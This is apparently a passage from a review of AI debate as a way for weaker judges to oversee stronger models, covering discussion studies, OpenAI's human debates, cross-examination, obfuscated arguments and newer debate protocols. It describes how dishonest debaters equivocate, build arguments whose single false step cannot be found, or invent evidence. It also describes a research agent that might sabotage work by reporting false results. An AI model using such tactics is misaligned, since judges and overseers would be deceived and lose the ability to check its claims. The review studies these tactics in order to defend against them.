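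Groups sometimes follow a minority with better reasons. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), groups rarely overturned a wrong consensus, but these reversals contributed more to accuracy than any other kind of change. They seem to be exceptions, though. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the majority's initial answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model.

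### Holding agents to their first answers

Choi and colleagues also tested rules that stop some agents from revising. The results below are averages over the seven benchmarks after five rounds:

- When every agent could revise, the group was right 70.8% of the time.
- When an agent had to keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, the group was right 75.2% of the time.
- When an agent had to keep any correct answer it gave, the group was right 82.9% of the time.

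Fixing the popular answers helped, but the result was still slightly below the 76.9% from voting without discussion. Fixing the correct answers worked much better, reaching 82.9%, but that rule requires already knowing which answers are correct. It also preserves lucky guesses, so this figure is best read as an upper limit.

Models may hold on to an answer just because they can see that they gave it. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-4B gave in to other agents on 89% of questions when its earlier answer was hidden, and on 8% when that answer was visible. This effect may be much weaker in other models. The researchers also found internal signs that some models still represented their original answer after giving in, so agents may still differ internally when their stated answers agree.

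An agent that never changes its answer may not persuade the others. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes simulated populations in which up to a tenth of the agents were stubborn. With one model, the share of populations that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%, while the average opinion hardly changed. This would be a failure for a group that needs a joint answer, but a judge in an adversarial debate needs the disagreement to last, since otherwise nobody will challenge a wrong answer.

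Discouraging debaters from changing their answers can also prevent helpful changes. Hao and colleagues gave the copies most likely to adopt another's answer a prompt that encouraged independence. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

*The Consistency Illusion* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent may change its answer only if another agent offers better evidence or it finds a factual error in its own reasoning. Cooperative agents can try to apply this rule themselves, but in an adversarial debate each side would have an incentive to misapply it, so the judge would have to decide whether a change was justified. *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (2026) is stricter and fixes a safety decision from the documents alone, before any discussion starts.

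Some recent models change their answers far less often. Qian had groups that included GPT-5.6 models discuss 50 questions of political and social opinion. Members ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. When told to be friendly, they reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile, but these instructions affected their answers much less. Stated agreement may therefore be a poor sign that a debater has changed its mind. However, these questions had no correct answers, and the members could see their initial answers throughout, which may have made them less likely to change.

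### From discussion to adversarial debate

None of these studies tests what happens when debaters can change their answers and are rewarded for winning before a weaker judge. *TRACE* (2026) warns that the guarantees of formal debate, which assume optimal play and a particular kind of judge, don't apply to ordinary discussion. Results from discussion are just as hard to apply to formal debate, because a debater who gave up a right answer would lose the game, while an agent in a discussion faces no penalty. Training would therefore probably make debaters much less agreeable.

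If an untrained debater tends to abandon right answers when others disagree, a dishonest opponent might get it to concede without a good argument. A ban on conceding, like the one in Carro and colleagues' instructions, protects against this. The rates at which models change their answers in discussion studies are some evidence that the protection is useful, but they can't show how much accuracy it would add.

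Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, come closer to a comparison. They asked pairs of models to find errors in another model's responses in three debate formats. In the competitive format, the debaters defended opposite verdicts before a judge. In the consensus format, they tried to agree. In the collaborative format, they were to supply missing evidence and accept each other's correct points.

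In four of the six pairs, the competitive format scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, on a measure that penalises missed errors heavily. Its debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. In the consensus format, stronger models sometimes gave up correct judgements to agree with weaker ones. On average, only the collaborative format beat the better model working alone.

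This result matters to anyone who wants to use untrained models as opponents. But the collaborative format also checked quotations and asked debaters to look for flaws in their own claims, so permission to concede may explain only part of its success. One of the debating models also acted as judge, whereas scalable oversight needs a judge weaker than the debaters.

Chen and colleagues also prove that competition alone does not guarantee improvement. If both debaters' messages are unrelated to the truth, the judge does best to ignore them, and neither debater can then gain by changing its messages. This is a worst case, and they acknowledge that other experiments found competitive debate informative. Their proof that collaboration does at least as well as competition assumes that each debater wants to give the judge information about the truth. In AI debate, training has to create that motive,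 and a debater rewarded only for winning would accept its opponent's correct points only when that helped it win.

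## Fixing the details of an argument as well as the answer

A debater who never changes its answer can still change the argument for it. In a small version of the prime-counting debate, Alice says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She divides her total into three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the second count, Alice can say that "between" includes 5 itself, so 5 and 7 make two. If he then objects that she has counted 5 twice, she can say that "between" leaves 5 out, without changing her total or either count.

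*Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debates between people at OpenAI, uses this example to explain a recurring problem.

### Evasions in OpenAI's human debates

In the second half of 2019, the team had people debate in place of AI systems. Two debaters who understood a problem argued in front of a judge who didn't, one for the right answer and the other for a clearly worse one. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but easily mislead people. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

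In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. These debates didn't work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Liars ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or complained that they were too vague. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The liar asked what this meant and added a new question, which gained time and moved the discussion away from the original question.

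Liars also did well when they chose how to break the problem down. Within a misleading breakdown, every claim a liar made could be true, and the honest debater ended up attacking the liar's case instead of presenting a better one.

The team considered pre-commitment as a remedy, along with several formal styles of argument. But when they used these stricter formats to try to make liars commit to a specific claim, the liars could often reinterpret it to suit whatever they were arguing at the time. The team mostly debated among themselves and fixed problems as they found them, so they did not measure how often this happened.

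Under the rules the team settled on, each debater supports their side with two to four claims, and both then object to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede or challenge each objection. The next round deals with just one challenged objection, and this continues until the judge decides a very narrow dispute, which settles the whole debate. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

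In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano list the problems they had found and the rule they added for each. The table shows the main ones.

| What a liar could do | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Avoid precise answers and steer away from weak points | Both sides state separate claims, and each round narrows to one dispute |
| Make true claims that together give a false impression | Debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support |
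| Change what an earlier statement meant | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater |
| Return to the same question again and again | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a small part of one's score |
| Claim to be 99.99% sure when 98% is right | Scores depend on how far off a probability is |

The last rule stops a liar from gaining by exaggerating. If the judge picked whoever had given the true outcome the higher probability, the liar's 99.99% would beat an honest 98% in 98 cases out of 100. With a logarithmic score, the liar gains 0.02 on the honest debater when the claim is true but loses 5.3 when it is false, so on average the liar loses about 0.09.

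### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

The air bubble puzzle also led to a dispute over a single term. The water level doesn't change, but one debater argued that when the air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

Suppose the ice weighs 90 grams and has a volume of 100 cubic centimetres, with a 20-cubic-centimetre air bubble entirely below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the iceberg takes up 90 cubic centimetres under water: 70 of ice and 20 of air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until the ice alone displaces 90 cubic centimetres, up from 70, which leaves the total unchanged.

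The liar needs two claims, that the displacement increases and that this makes the water spill over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but the water doesn't spill over. If it means the ice and the air, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. No single meaning makes both claims true, but the liar can defend whichever claim the honest debater attacks by choosing the meaning that makes it true.

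The honest debater could try to explain all this, but the limit is 250 characters and the judge may never have thought about displacement before. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably. They therefore added cross-examination, which works like this:

1. When the liar makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the liar as it is at that moment.
2. The honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy has seen nothing that came after the statement, so it doesn't know which claim the honest debater will attack.
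3. The honest debater can repeat the question about ten times, each time to a fresh copy, and choose which answer to show the judge.
4. If the usual answer is "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the claim about spilling. If it is "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases.
5. If the liar then switches to the other meaning, the honest debater shows the judge what the copy said.

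The liar cannot easily keep both meanings open. If each copy chose one at random, ten questions would produce both answers with a probability of 99.8%. The liar's best option is to decide every detail in advance, as if the rules required the whole argument in writing. A copy could also refuse to answer, for instance by calling the question badly framed, but the honest debater can quote the refusal if the liar later relies on the claim.

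Language models are easy to question in this way. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) suggests removing the later messages from the model's input. The OpenAI team needed substitutes for this method with human debaters. One was to rewind the debate to the original statement whenever an answer surprised the opponent, and replay it with that answer fixed. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep rewinding. Another was to give each debater a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement and answered in the debater's place.

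Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination looked promising in practice. In theory, it expands the range of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class believed to be larger. Even checking a proposed solution to a problem in NEXP can take exponential time. This result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

The researchers were less confident about training. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with one another but its opponent can't predict their answers, and the opponent is a copy of the same model. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates can't confer in secret and lose unless they make the same move. They think the game has no equilibrium, so training on it could be unstable.

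### When the liar commits to everything and still wins

Cross-examination makes the liar settle on one argument, but the honest debater still has to find the mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano found that liars could often construct "obfuscated arguments", in which neither side could find the mistake.

Barnes once played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the distances were unequal. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't identify the mistake.

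Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for such arguments. Suppose Alice wants to defend a conclusion *F* that both debaters know is false. She picks a claim *A* that seems 50% likely to both of them, and says:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these statements is false. If *A* is true, the second is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first is false, while the second counts as true under the rules of logic. Bob knows this but can't tell which one is false. Alice then supports each statement with two more in the same way, so there are four statements, one of them false. After ten levels there are 1,024 statements. Only one is false, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true.

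Alice can write down all 1,024 statements in advance, define every term and answer every question about them consistently. Having to fix the details doesn't hurt her, because she never needs to change them. Bob can't do better than picking a statement at random, so if the judge checks just one, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing Alice. Even 50 checks would expose her less than 5% of the time.

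The judge can't just reject arguments like this, because honest ones can look the same. If all 1,024 statements are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, a dishonest opponent can still insist that there is a mistake somewhere that nobody could be expected to find. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for some of their physics problems, they reached about 30 claims before the argument was half complete. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims.

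Both debaters can know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. Large numbers provide a clear example. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and finding those can be practically impossible. If Alice says that such a number has no prime factor below some value and none above it, Bob knows that at least one of her claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, since Bob could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They found no equally clear warning sign in the physics arguments.

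Random checks work when a false conclusion needs many false claims. In Li and colleagues' example of the mislabelled papers, ten checks would expose Alice at least 94% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted with arguments that are either short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes, but they thought many important decisions had no such argument behind them.

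### Writing out every step before the opponent replies

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, avoids obfuscation by making Alice follow an agreed procedure and write out every step of her argument before Bob says anything. Bob then names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

The name refers to the limited work required of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs roughly enough computation to carry out the procedure once, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge makes the same small number of human judgements however long the procedure is. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest side wins every time.

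Bob can find a false step by carrying out the procedure himself and comparing the results. This wouldn't work for the 1,024 statements, which neither debater could settle individually. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that a person could check each step directly, and that the debaters can predict what that person would say.

They also allow for judgements that people disagree on. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, she states the probability that a person would see such a flaw. Suppose she says three quarters and Bob objects. The organisers ask a number of people about that study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

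This version needs a further assumption, because small errors in many of Alice's probabilities could add up and change the conclusion. The assumption is that if no judgement's probability changes by more than a given amount, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than *K* times that amount. The honest side then wins at least 60% of debates, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the outcome as reliable as needed.

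The number of human judgements grows with *K*<sup>2</sup> but not with the length of the procedure. Even so, with the constants in the researchers' proof, which they probably chose for convenience, *K* = 1 would require almost 20 million judgements of the disputed step.

The length of the written argument is a more basic limitation. A model that had written a large program would also have to document why every part of it worked, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI system might reach an answer through a fairly short computation, while a version that people could check would be far too long to write. The debaters could then explore only part of the long version, so Alice could hide a mistake in the rest.

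### Committing to probabilities

Prover-estimator debate keeps the debate short and no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice commits to claims, as before, and Bob commits to probabilities:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then lists the sub-claims that her argument depends on.
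3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. In the final round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

In each round, Alice says whether Bob's previous probability was too high or too low, and she earns a reward if his new probabilities contradict it in that direction. Suppose Bob says that a claim is 30% likely, and Alice says this is too low. She offers two sub-claims that together prove the claim, and Bob says there is an 80% chance that both are true. His two estimates are 50 points apart, and Alice's reward is proportional to that gap. If she had said "too high", she would have lost the same amount.

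Bob can now defeat the 1,024-statement argument. He opens by giving *F* a probability of zero. When Alice offers "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*", he gives each a 50% chance but says they can't both be true, which agrees with his opening number. He gives each statement 75% at the next level and 99.9% at the tenth. If Alice says that 99.9% is too low, she gains about 0.001 when the judge finds the statement true and loses about 0.999 when it is false. Because only one statement in 1,024 is false, her average gain is zero.

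Alice can also earn an opening reward. The organisers draw a yes or no at random using Bob's opening probability, and she gets the reward if it matches her answer. Since Bob gave *F* no chance, claiming that *F* is true won't earn her this reward either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that Bob has a similar response to any strategy Alice uses, even a dishonest one. It limits her average reward to at most what her correct answers earn plus a small chosen margin. Bob needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that doesn't depend on how hard her sub-claims are but grows quickly with the number of sub-claims in each round. One part of this factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide her argument into small groups of sub-claims.

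An honest Alice is guaranteed a positive average reward against any Bob if she knows the right answer to every sub-claim that comes up and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its sub-claims can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where the rules set *ρ* in advance.

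For example, suppose Alice claims that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. Her conclusion would be overturned only if a quarter of those favourable studies were wrong. The chance of that is at most four times the chance that a given one is wrong, so her argument is stable with *ρ* = 4. An argument that needs all 100 of its sub-claims to be true has *ρ* = 100, because each could have only a 1% chance of being false even if one of them is certain to be false.

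Any argument is stable for a large enough *ρ*, but large values make the debate impractical. If the argument has *d* levels below the original question, an honest Alice's guaranteed reward is

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}.$$

With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, this is only 1/256, and Bob has to keep the gains from dishonesty even smaller. The researchers accept that Alice will lose with some correct but unstable arguments, because both debaters may be unable to tell these from obfuscated ones. Their first definition of stability was faulty and led to an error in the main theorem, which three of them later found and corrected.

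In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) examine what would have to be true for a company to rely on this protocol. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest.

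Buhl and colleagues' safety case includes the claim that small changes in the probabilities don't affect the outcome of the debate. They don't yet know how to support this claim, so they leave its evidence blank. They argue that instability wouldn't make the agent unsafe, because the protocol would return no answer to an unstable question. But if many of the company's research questions were unstable, the protocol wouldn't be very useful.

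Buhl and colleagues also admit that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, doesn't prevent Alice from using a term in different senses in different sub-claims. The judge sees only the claim at the end of the branch that Alice pursues. In the iceberg debate, a judge thinking of the ice could accept that the displacement increases, while a judge thinking of the whole iceberg could accept that an increase makes the water spill over. Bob's probabilities have to match what judges would say, so he would have to rate both claims as likely even though he knew the conclusion was false. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol can combine cross-examination with prover-estimator debate.
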